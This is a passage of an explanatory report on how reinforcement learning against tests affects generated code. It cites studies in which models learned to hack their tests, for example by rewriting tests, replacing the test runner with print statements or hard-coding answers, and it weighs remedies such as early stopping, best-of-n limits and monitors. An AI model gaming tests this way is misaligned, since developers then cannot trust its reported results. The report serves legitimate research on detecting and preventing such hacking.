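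Rewarding "Tuesday" also made "iron" more common by 20 percentage points, "seven" by 12 and "river" by 10, because the model had begun to write a different kind of story in which a weekday made sense. Rewarding "copper", which fits naturally into a forest story, had almost no such side effects. A reward for one feature can therefore change others that nobody scores, especially if the rewarded feature fits badly with what the model would otherwise write.

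Evidence from code is mixed. In *Steering RL Training*, reinforcement learning amplified test hacking in a model with 4 billion parameters that had hacked or tried to hack its tests only 0.09% of the time before training. But EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that in many variations of reinforcement learning on code, models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

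A likely reason for the difference is that a single word can go into any story, while an exploit may need several correct steps before it earns anything. Partial credit could help a model find the exploit sooner, because defeating only some of the tests would already earn a reward.

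## Stopping training early and sampling less

Rare hacks usually take many updates to spread, so a developer can leave the reward unchanged and stop training before a hack takes over. In a simplified model of training, early stopping is equivalent to a KL penalty. Suppose each update multiplies every program's probability by exp(η·r), where r is the program's reward and η is a fixed step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After T updates the multiplier is exp(η·T·r), which gives the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/(η·T). Halving the number of updates therefore has the same effect as doubling β.

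The table applies this model to three tasks with a pass/fail reward and η = 0.02. On the broken task, only hacks can pass.

| Updates | Date task: programs that pass | Hard task: programs that pass honestly | Broken task: hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 2% |
| 50 | 40% | 3% | 5% |
| 100 | 65% | 7% | 13% |
| 150 | 83% | 17% | 29% |
| 250 | 97% | 60% | 75% |

Stopping after 100 updates keeps more than half of the possible improvement on the date task and holds the hack to 13%, but the model has barely begun to learn the hard task. No stopping point would let the model learn the hard task before the hack, because honest solutions start out rarer than the hack. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also makes the hack appear sooner, since it enlarges updates on tasks that few programs pass. As with the penalty, lookup tables still make up a tenth of the passing date programs.

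### A rule for when to stop

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for stopping training before true quality can fall. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, and treat both the metric and true quality as weighted sums of these frequencies. Each set of weights defines a direction, and θ is the angle between the two directions. Training can at first move straight in the metric's direction, but when a frequency reaches zero and can't fall further, the path has to turn. After a turn, continuing along the path may lower true quality.

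For example, suppose a policy writes three versions of a function equally often. The slow version has a speed-up of 1, the clear version 2 and the tangled version 3. Their values to the user are 0, 3 and 1. The table shows the steepest path towards higher speed-up, where distance is measured in a straight line between the lists of probabilities.

| Point on the path | Slow | Clear | Tangled | Average speed-up | Average value | Speed-up gained per unit of distance |
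|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 | 1.33 | – |
| Turn | 0% | 33% | 67% | 2.67 | 1.67 | 1.41 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Replacing slow programs with tangled ones raises the value, but replacing clear programs with tangled ones lowers it. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop before the first step for which

(gain in the metric) / (distance moved) < sin(θ)·L

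where L is the largest gain per unit of distance in any direction, here 1.41. The angle in this example is about 71°, so the threshold is 1.34. Training completes the first stretch and stops at the turn, where the value is highest. The rule works because a step that gains little for its distance is at a wide angle to the metric's direction. Some measure of quality within θ of the metric would then fall.

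The rule assumes that the developer knows an upper limit for the angle θ. If she wrongly set that limit at 20°, the threshold would be 0.48, and training would continue until the value fell to 1. Karwowski and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, the stopping point is the best on the path if the gain per unit of distance never rises along it. If the gain does rise, the rule may stop at a poor point, but it still prevents a fall.

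They tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated mazes of states. Without it, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses so much because it stops training as soon as any quality measure within the angle would start to fall, even if the user's own measure would have kept rising.

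Applying the rule to code would be hard. A developer could estimate θ from expert judgements of sample programs, as the researchers suggest, but measuring the distance between two policies takes a lot of computation when they can write an enormous number of programs. As a rough substitute, the developer could track how much the metric rises per nat of drift. A sharp slowdown suggests that the easy improvements have been made, although it doesn't show that quality has begun to fall.

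### Signals a developer can watch

Hidden tests are the most direct check on correctness. As lookup tables spread, the hidden-test score would fall behind the visible-test score. But hidden tests miss some errors. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a program that passed a benchmark's whole test suite but failed on a newly generated input. And if tangled parsers replaced clear ones because they passed more often, the hidden-test score would keep rising even as the code became harder to follow.

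The gap between visible and hidden test scores can be a sign of special-casing, but it can also widen just because the pass rate rises. If a tenth of the programs that pass the visible tests fail the hidden ones, the gap grows from 2 points at a visible pass rate of 20% to 10 points at 100%, even though the policy hasn't become more inclined to cheat. The share of visible passes that fail the hidden tests avoids this problem because it stays at a tenth.

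Even this share includes honest mistakes. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that mishandled overlapping time intervals but passed because the visible tests didn't include any. They therefore used a language model to look for copied test values and hard-coded answers. Its labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of human annotators.

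A developer can measure drift without judging quality, so she can track it at every step. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If the same is true for code, she could set a limit from one run and reuse it in the next. But a hack confined to a few tasks would barely raise average drift. If, on 1% of its tasks, a policy went from rewriting the tests once in 1,000 attempts to rewriting them every time, the average would rise by only 0.07 nats, compared with 1.61 for learning to pass the date task every time.

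People who read samples can judge how readable the code is and how easy it is to change, which the other signals don't measure, but they need many samples. If 1% of programs contain a hack, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. Gradual decline is harder to detect. If the share of clear programs fell from 44% to 33%, samples of 100 programs before and after the drop would differ by only about 1.6 standard errors on average, which could easily be chance. With 400 programs in each sample, the difference would be about 3.2 standard errors. Reviewers should not know which checkpoint a program came from, since they may expect later ones to be worse.

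Ideally, a developer would get a warning before any hack appears. EleutherAI tried to estimate the probability of rare exploits by starting the model's reasoning with text that leads towards one. The text came from a copy of the model trained on exploits, so the researchers corrected for how unlikely the original model was to write it. Early in training, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low, but their trend correctly separated the kinds of exploit that later became common from those that did not.

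This was an easy test because it mostly required telling a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data. The training was also supervised, with no reinforcement learning. Searching the model's reasoning for signs of intent would have missed most of the exploits at an early checkpoint, where 62.5% of the 56 exploits came from reasoning that contained no exploit-related words such as "cheat" or "bypass". At a later checkpoint, the figure was 16.7% of 192.

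### When hacking begins

In the experiments on code, hacking often began well before the planned end of training. Qwen3-4B, which had hacked or tried to hack only 0.09% of the time before training, could replace the function that ran its tests with its own. It learned this hack after about 80 to 100 of the 200 steps in each run. In the final evaluation, 79% of its answers passed only because of the replacement, and another 14% were correct but replaced the function anyway.

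A low hacking rate midway through training can also be misleading. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters similar access to their tests and saw the same sequence with five random seeds for each model.

| Steps | What the models did |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Often rewrote the tests, but with checks that their own programs failed |
| 10–25 | Mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success |
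| From about 25 | Replaced the tests with print statements, which always passed |

Hacking was declining at step 20 because the early attempts had earned too little reward, but a developer who checked then might have concluded that the model had learned not to hack. By the end of training, the larger model, Phi-4-mini, hacked 99.9% of the time when it had access to the tests. Without that access it solved 1.2% of the test problems, compared with 15.2% for a version that had never been able to change the tests.

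Wu and Tang attribute the return of hacking to a shortage of reward for honest solutions. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, but the weaker Llama model still did. They also limited how many correct programs could contribute to each update. The lower they set this limit, the sooner hacking returned in both models.

Khalifa and colleagues found a similar link with stalled progress. In their Countdown-Code environment, a model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it can edit both the problem file and the test file. During reinforcement learning, only two of eight models learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which were hacks, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Hacking started near zero and rose sharply within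 about 100 steps in the most susceptible models. It reached 80% to 90% in two of them, but Llama-3.1-8B still hardly hacked.

Some models began hacking when their honest performance levelled off, and others when it dropped. Stopping before the hack would have sacrificed little performance in the first group, because those models were no longer improving. For models whose honest performance dropped, an earlier checkpoint would have been better than the final model, but perhaps not as good as further honest training. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data for one of these models, it solved about 78% of the problems by the end, more than under any other remedy they tried.

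Stopping before onset can also mean giving up most of the training. Qwen3-4B would have used fewer than half of its planned steps, and Wu and Tang's models only about an eighth. Both experiments used the same learning rate, yet hacking took hold at very different times, so a developer can't rely on a fixed number of steps. A developer can make better use of early stopping by saving checkpoints regularly and, when a hack appears, returning to one from before it spread, closing the loophole and continuing. This doesn't help with a slow loss of readability, which has no clear onset and no loophole to close.

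### How far best-of-n can go

Developers can limit optimization without training by choosing from fewer samples. To see how far best-of-n moves the output, assume that no two programs have the same score, and let u be a program's rank among everything the model might write, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample is equally likely to have any rank, so its density is 1. The best of n samples has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) over the selected programs, and the average of ln u over those programs is −1/n, so the divergence is

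ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 3.6 nats for n = 100, and ties make it smaller. With a pass/fail score on the date task, choosing from 16 samples moves the output by about 1.4 nats. More samples cannot move it beyond 1.61 nats, the shift from removing every failing program.

Best-of-n can only select a program that is among the n samples, so it makes no program more than n times as likely. The average harm therefore grows by a factor of at most n, whatever the metric measures. If the model writes a hack once in a million attempts, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million, whereas training could make it the usual answer. As with a quantilizer, this limit is the same for easy and hard tasks.

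But a factor of n can still be large. Suppose none of the model's programs solves a certain task, but 2% pass the tests anyway. The chance that at least one of n samples passes is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or 18% for n = 10 and 87% for n = 100. The table compares this task with the date task, assuming the developer submits a passing program if there is one and nothing otherwise. The last column is correct submissions minus wrong ones, averaged over the two tasks.

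| Samples | Date task: correct | Date task: wrong | Unsolvable task: wrong | Correct minus wrong (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 2% | 2% | +7 |
| 5 | 61% | 7% | 10% | +22 |
| 10 | 80% | 9% | 18% | +27 |
| 100 | 90% | 10% | 87% | −3 |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of samples is about 11. By then the model has probably solved the date task, so a task that still has no passing program is likely to be the unsolvable one. If the first ten attempts fail, a program that passes on the eleventh is about as likely to be wrong as right.

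### Resampling with imperfect tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real models. They sampled at least 200 programs for each of HumanEval's simple Python problems, accepted those that passed the original tests, and checked them against HumanEval+'s much larger test suite. The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts because the models solved the easy tasks early, and false passes were more likely on the harder tasks that remained.

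The researchers then gave each correct submission a value of 1 and each false pass a penalty between 0 and 8. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the comparison. With a low penalty it was much higher for some models, and with a high enough penalty it was zero, so the developer would do better not to use the model. These figures also assume that computation is free.

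False passes also limit how much a weak model can gain from resampling. Even with unlimited attempts, its accuracy cannot exceed the share of its passing programs that are correct. Several of the weaker models could therefore never match GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. When Stroebl and colleagues read ten false passes, they found ordinary bugs, such as a missing case for an empty list or a loop too slow for long inputs. So resampling makes ordinary bugs, as well as hacks, more common among the submitted programs.

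Stroebl and colleagues also measured some aspects of readability. They asked the models to follow rules on naming, comments, line length and function length, and compared false passes with programs that passed the larger suite. False passes followed every rule less well, for every model. Sampling more on hard tasks may therefore lower readability as well as correctness. But part of the difference may come from the tasks, since harder ones produce more false passes and may also make the rules harder to follow. The measurements don't show whether the design was simple or easy to change.

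Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the limit on resampling. Let p be the share of programs that are correct, t the share of correct programs that the tests accept, and f the share of wrong programs that they accept. A random sample then passes with probability s = t·p + f·(1 − p), and the chance of submitting a correct program after n samples is

(t·p/s)·(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

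The first factor is the share of passing programs that are correct, which more samples cannot change. For the date parser, it is 0.18/0.20, or 90%. The second factor is the chance that at least one of the n samples passes. Because the formula applies to one task at a time, the share of false passes across all tasks can still rise with n.

Iyengar reused Stroebl and colleagues' programs for HumanEval and a similar benchmark, and added more than 80,000 programs for harder contest problems. On HumanEval, the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by the weak model Vicuna-7B but 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models produce more false passes, because they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. That share can be lower for a strong model because it writes fewer wrong programs to begin with. If GPT-4o were right 90%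 of the time and Vicuna-7B 10%, and the tests accepted every correct program, about 3% of GPT-4o's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna-7B's.

On the contest problems, the public tests rarely accepted a wrong program, and drawing more samples continued to help. Iyengar's method submitted a correct program for 7.1% of the problems with a budget equal to 16 samples from a model with 8 billion parameters, and for 15.3% with 16 times that budget. A limit of ten samples would have lost many correct programs here and given very little protection, so a developer needs to know how often her tests accept wrong programs before deciding how many samples to draw.

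## What is known about the quality that the reward does not score

A developer can find out how often her tests accept wrong programs by writing more tests. It is harder to find out how optimization affects readability, security or ease of change, because the reward does not score these qualities and someone has to measure them separately. Even if they get worse as test scores rise, a weaker incentive will help only if the incentive is causing the decline.

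### How rarely researchers check

The 628 studies in Kadam's October 2026 review all tested ways of making generated code more readable, faster or more secure. Only 70 (11%) measured any of these qualities other than the one they were trying to improve. The share was similar among studies that trained a model (15 of 124). Most studies (84%) measured correctness, but often without showing how the technique affected it. Among 561 reported improvements, correctness also improved in 257. It stayed the same, fell or was mixed in 143, and the other 161 reports omit the direction of any change. There is almost no evidence on whether making code faster or more secure also makes it harder to read.

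The review is a preprint by a single author, Kadam, who used the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to screen the abstracts, read most of the full texts and extract the data, and then reviewed its decisions. A colleague who had not seen those decisions repeated a sample of them and agreed with the model on 91% of the sampled abstracts, 80% of the full texts and 79% of the directions of effect. Kadam also left out 687 reports because their full text was unavailable. Errors at these rates could change the count of 70 considerably, but studies that measure anything beyond their target would still be a minority.

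### Better models write cleaner code

Kadam also tested thirteen current models on programming contests held after July 1, 2026, and measured the quality of the code each model wrote for other benchmarks. The table shows how strongly each quality correlates with the contest score across the models.

| Quality | Correlation with contest score |
|---|---|
| Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | −0.96 |
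| Maintainability as rated by a language model | 0.90 |
| Security warnings per 1,000 lines | −0.97 |
| Share of programs that both work and resist attack | 0.97 |
| Efficiency, by number of processor instructions | 0.22 |

In these results, the models with the highest scores write the cleanest programs, and only efficiency is nearly unrelated to the score. If rewards for passing tests always made code worse, we would expect those models to write the messiest programs.

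This is good for users, but it is weak evidence about incentives, because the models differ in size, data and training methods, and some of their developers may have rewarded quality directly. Models can also improve on a quality while still doing worse on it than on passing tests, as seems to be the case with security. On SusVibes, a benchmark of changes to real codebases, the frontier models' task pass rates are 38 to 44 percentage points higher for functional tests than for security tests.

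### Code that agents keep extending

Most of Kadam's measurements use short programs, which a model writes once and never has to change. *SlopCodeBench* makes agents build on their own earlier code. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the code so far, but no tests and no record of its earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for JavaScript and C++, and by the fifth checkpoint has to support Go, Rust and Java as well. If it scattered Python-specific logic through the first version, it has to rewrite much of that version.

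The benchmark measures two kinds of decline. The first is *erosion*, the concentration of a program's complexity in a few complicated functions. Each function has a mass,

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

where complexity is roughly the number of separate paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity is above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones 12 each, so erosion is 200/320, or about 0.63. The second measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

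Across fifteen models, erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, a program's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines as the model added another pair of nearly identical branches for each new option. Agents' code had an average erosion of 0.68 and verbosity of 0.44, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion also rose in 53% of the projects' histories, so people's code declines too, but less often and more slowly. The speeds are only loosely comparable, because a checkpoint always adds a feature while a commit may only fix a typo.

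The results for successive models from the same company are more useful for understanding incentives. In the table, a checkpoint counts as solved if the program passes all the tests of the main functions in the specification.

| Model | Checkpoints solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
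| GPT-5.2 Codex | 56.1% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models both improved by 8 to 11 points in the share of checkpoints solved, but erosion rose slightly in Anthropic's and fell by a third in OpenAI's. So test scores can improve while structure gets either better or worse. Kadam, who also ran *SlopCodeBench*, found a correlation of −0.97 between erosion and success on a different benchmark of repository tasks. Across the fifteen models in the original results, the correlation between erosion and checkpoints solved is only about −0.3, and it disappears without GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The link between ability and clean structure therefore seems to depend a good deal on which models a researcher includes.

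### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

Erosion and verbosity are themselves automatic scores, and a reviewer might not mind a long function that is easy to follow. METR (2026) therefore asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, to review 296 patches by five AI models and 47 by human programmers. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch.

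The projects had accepted all 47 human patches in the past, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored an average of 24 percentage points higher on the automatic tests than with the maintainers. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

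The maintainers rejected some of these patches for failing to fix the problem or breaking other code rather than for unmeasured quality, and The Decoder points out that many rejections were of this kind. Better tests could catch these false passes. The reasons for rejection also changed between models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the share of acceptable patches barely rose, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. From Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, most of the improvement was in quality. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on quality than Anthropic's models, whereas the opposite holds on erosion for later models from both companies.

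The gap between test scores and maintainers' scores may be widening, but the evidence is weak. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' scores (standard error 5.5). Among models that were the best of their time, the difference is 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). The most recent model in the comparison is Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Every model had a single attempt without feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting might solve many of the remaining problems.

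The SWE-bench patches are small, with the human versions changing about 17 lines on average. METR's *Research Update* (2025) looked at 18 larger tasks from two open-source projects, whose human versions average more than 500 lines. On these tasks too, agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could use as it was, because it lacked tests, broke the project's formatting rules or had other quality problems.

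### Projects that adopted an AI editor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect on whole projects by comparing 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. For each month from January 2024 to August 2025, the study recorded how much code each project added and used the analyzer SonarQube to check the code's quality. Its method, *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change in the comparison projects from the change in the adopting ones. The result is the effect of adopting Cursor, provided the two groups would otherwise have developed alike.

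Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as much code in the first month, but the gain was gone after two months. The decline in quality lasted, with analyzer warnings up 30% and complexity up 42%. The change in duplicated code was not significant. Both effects were stronger in projects where the people who had set up Cursor made most of the commits.

Much of this decline comes from the amount of code, since a larger program has more places for a warning to appear. When He and colleagues used a second model that allows more fully for the growth of each codebase, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to 9%. The remaining 9% is better evidence that Cursor made the code itself more complicated.

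The researchers suggest that models may write needlessly complicated code "perhaps because" their training puts passing tests ahead of readability. The study cannot test this, because it compares projects with and without a tool whose users could choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers who suddenly receive far more code may also review it less carefully, which would raise complexity even if the models had been trained with a perfect reward.

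### Selecting harder from the same model

Best-of-n tests the effect of incentive strength more cleanly, because the model stays the same and only the number of samples changes. Kadam did this with Claude Opus 5.5 and three open models, choosing from 4, 8 or 16 programs. The ranking took account of warnings from Pylint and two security tools. This reverses the usual roles, since the ranking scores tidiness and the hidden tests measure the unscored quality.

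Choosing from four programs reduced maintainability warnings by 6 to 8 per 1,000 lines on every model, and larger samples reduced them further. But on two of the open models, both versions of Google's Gemma 4, correctness on the hidden tests of HumanEval+ fell as the number of samples grew. With four samples, it was 2.1 and 2.8 points lower than with one, within the margins of error of 3.2 and 4.1 points. Correctness rose by 1.7 points on Claude Opus 5.5 and by 3.6 points on the weakest of the four models.

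We would expect these losses when a selection rule ignores part of what makes a program good, but they may be specific to HumanEval+. Models have probably seen its problems in training, and the larger Gemma model already solved 96% of them, so its score had much more room to fall than to rise. On problems from contests held after the models were trained, correctness did not change measurably. On another benchmark, BaxBench, the share of programs that both worked and withstood attacks rose by 7 to 8 percentage points for the three open models. The ranking did not use attack results, but it penalized security warnings, and selecting for fewer warnings also selected for safer programs. Having fewer warnings and withstanding attacks thus behave like complementary tasks in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory.

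Kadam also tested a stronger way of pursuing the same metric, an *analyzer loop*, in which the model reads the warnings about its program and revises it to remove them. Compared with a single attempt, the loop eliminated 61% to 64% of the maintainability warnings on every model. But a language model that judged readability and maintainability rated the loop's programs 0.17 to 0.54 points lower than best-of-four's on a five-point scale, across all four models. Human raters also rated them slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. On HumanEval+, the larger Gemma model scored 9.9 points lower with the loop than with a single attempt, even though the loop kept a revision only if it passed the public tests.

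The loop is the clearest case here of one model improving on a metric while other measures get worse. It doesn't show what training would do, because it changes a finished program rather than the policy. The method also changes along with the strength of the incentive, so the results don't form a simple series from weak to strong incentives.

A model can adapt to a metric even without any reward. In the experiment by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, models that had finished training wrote different programs when they could see the tests, although no score depended on their answers. Given five attempts at each task, they solved 29% to 37% of the tasks without the tests and 57% to 72% with them. Some did better when the prompt forbade them to use the tests than when it allowed them to. The researchers read programs that had changed markedly between prompts and identified four recurring strategies.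 The most common was refining the program to suit the tests. They attribute this behaviour to pretraining, in which a model learns to use every clue in the text to predict what comes next. Hiding the tests may therefore prevent some special-casing that a weaker reward would leave in place.

### Does the reward cause the weakness?

None of these studies compares training runs that differ only in the strength of the incentive and then measures readability, complexity or security. Golechha and colleagues varied β but counted hacks instead. Dai and colleagues replaced raw speed-up with tiers, and measured correctness and speed. The evidence on quality that the reward does not score therefore comes from comparisons in which much else also differs, and it fits two different explanations.

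One explanation is that training on tests makes a model stop using abilities it still has. If so, a simple request should bring some of them back. *SlopCodeBench* offers some support for this. It gave three models a prompt that listed common kinds of verbose and overcomplicated code and told the models to avoid them.

| Model | Erosion, plain prompt | Erosion, quality prompt | All tests passed, plain prompt | All tests passed, quality prompt |
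|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

The models could evidently write much better-structured code than they did by default. When they did, two of them passed all the tests at fewer checkpoints, with GPT-5.5 losing about 11 of the 196. This suggests that structure and correctness trade off within a model, even though they rise together across Kadam's thirteen models. If so, a reward for tests alone would favour passing the tests over structuring the code well, and economic theory recommends a weaker incentive in that situation.

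But the prompt only lowered the starting level, and the code still deteriorated from checkpoint to checkpoint with every model except GPT-5.4. In Kadam's tests, where a model wrote short programs in a single attempt, a general instruction to write good code increased maintainability warnings on all four models, by 4 to 7 per 1,000 lines. Such an instruction may be too vague, or short programs may have little structure to improve.

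Two known side effects of training might also explain verbosity. Kadam cites research showing that models trained on human preferences earn higher rewards largely by writing longer answers, and that an imbalance in GRPO lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. These findings are about answers in general, and nobody seems to have shown that the same effects make programs longer. The most direct example of training worsening a quality the reward does not score is still DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose reasoning became less readable.

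The other explanation is that models had these weaknesses before they were rewarded for passing tests. Kadam's review describes a study in which GitHub Copilot wrote 1,689 programs for situations that invite security mistakes, and about 40% of them were vulnerable. At the time, in 2021, Copilot ran on a version of OpenAI's Codex, which had learned to program by predicting public code. In another study, Copilot was tested on situations where human programmers had once introduced a vulnerability, and it reproduced the mistake more often than the later fix. Models learn from code with an average erosion of 0.34, so it would be surprising if the code they write had no erosion.

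A third possibility is that the agents' working conditions are to blame. In *SlopCodeBench*, an agent starts every checkpoint without knowing why it designed the program as it did. A human programmer who lost her memory after each feature would probably also patch the nearest function instead of reorganizing the whole program.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they call for different remedies. A larger β or an earlier stop helps if training on the reward has made the code more tangled, but if the reference model already writes tangled code, these changes only reduce the number of correct programs.

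To separate the explanations, researchers could train several policies from one reference model on the same tasks, with different values of β, and have reviewers grade programs from each without knowing which policy produced them. The results may depend on which programs they grade. In one version of the date-parser example, 44 of the 100 original programs have a clear structure, but only 5 of the 20 that pass do. The table applies the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to this version.

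| β | Programs that pass | Clear, among all programs | Clear, among passing programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 44% | 25% |
| 1 | 40% | 39% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 33% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 26% | 25% |

A reviewer who saw only passing programs, as METR's maintainers did, would find no effect of β, even though clear programs become much rarer in the policy's output. Reviewing every program would reveal the decline, but not whether training had worsened the model's style or only removed failing programs that happened to be clear. Grading both sets would separate these explanations, because if clear programs also become rarer among those that pass, training has done more than filter out failures. The grading should also include having someone who did not write each program make a later change to it, since a program can look tidy and still be hard to extend. With 400 programs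 each from the reference model and three trained policies, reviewers would have to grade 1,600 programs, which takes far more work than running their tests.

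## Measuring more instead of rewarding less

If reviewers can grade code well enough to show that training has made it worse, a developer can add their grades, or an automatic substitute, to the reward. She then has less reason to weaken the incentive to pass tests. Weakening it slows learning, especially on hard tasks, and a better measure might protect quality without this slowdown.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports the strongest results for this view. The team, which develops Alibaba's language models, trained coding agents on bug reports from GitHub projects, with pass/fail tests as the reward, and then added two checks. A judge agent inspected each training task and filtered out those with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match them. A monitor watched the agents' commands and edits for shortcuts such as retrieving the original fix. Across three versions of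 SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both are shares of all tasks, the overall pass rate fell by about 8 points even though the agents became much more useful.

### What a second measure is worth

In the economists' example with competing tasks, adding a measure of code quality that is as noisy as the bug count raises the best bonus rate for fixing bugs. It also increases the joint gain over a fixed wage from 0.095 to 0.267, far more than the employer could achieve by adjusting the bug bonus alone.

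But suppose the programmer can also raise the quality score by padding her code with needless comments. The padding is worthless to the employer and doesn't make her other work more tiring. The table shows the best rates when padding is as tiring as improving the structure, and when it is a quarter as tiring.

| Measure of quality | Best rate for bugs | Best rate for quality | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
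| None | 0.29 | – | 0.095 |
| Noisy, but impossible to game | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.267 |
| Padding is equally tiring | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.212 |
| Padding is a quarter as tiring | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.155 |

Even the measure in the last row is worth having if the employer pays only a little for results on it. If he overlooks the padding and pays 0.40 for each task, the joint gain is −0.053, which is worse than a fixed wage. The advice to weaken incentives therefore applies to the new measure too. These figures include a risk premium, which doesn't apply to a model, but the order of the rows is the same without it.

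### Adding a quality score to GRPO

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, built a quality score from existing analyzers, such as Pylint and the security tool Bandit, and some checks of their own. Each problem found in a program has a weight, from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical fault. If W is the total weight, the quality score is 1/(1 + W), and the reward is

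0.2·format + 0.3·pass rate + 0.5·quality

They trained three small models, with and without the quality part, on 200 Python problems written by another model. The table shows the results on problems kept out of training.

| Model | Quality score, without → with | Tests passed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 56.7% → 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 60.1% → 60.9% |
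| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 30.5% → 21.7% |

A higher score could mean only that the models had learned to score well on the analyzers without writing better code. Robeyns and Aitchison therefore showed experts pairs of programs from the two Qwen versions, in random order and without saying which model wrote which. The experts preferred the program from the quality-trained model in 78.6% of 159 pairs (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%). This check matters because, in Kadam's comparison, an analyzer loop and fine-tuning beat best-of-n only on the warnings that their own analyzers counted. However, the experts only chose which program looked better, and nobody tried to change the code later.

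OLMo's correctness fell by almost 9 points, although Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that correctness did not suffer. The reward weights may explain the drop. One low-severity problem halves the quality score and lowers the reward by 0.25, nearly as much as failing every test. One medium-severity problem lowers it by 0.36, so a program that fails every test but has no quality problems earns more than a correct program with one medium-severity problem. A weak model that seldom finds a correct solution can earn more by cleaning up its incorrect programs.

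### Rewarding only tests or only quality

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, saw what happens when quality is the whole reward. In their early experiments, the model learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments, which contain no detectable faults. Their method, REAL, combines a quality check with tests:

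α·quality + (1 − α)·pass rate

Quality is 1 if an analyzer finds no fault and 0 otherwise, α sets the balance, and code that doesn't run earns −1.

They then trained the same models with each part alone and with both together. The table gives the results for a model with 7 billion parameters. SafeSQL has database tasks in which careless code lets an attacker insert commands into a query. For APPS+, a set of programming problems, the type checker MyPy measures maintainability by detecting faults such as missing type annotations.

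| Reward | SafeSQL: passes tests | SafeSQL: secure | SafeSQL: both | APPS+: passes tests | APPS+: maintainable | APPS+: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
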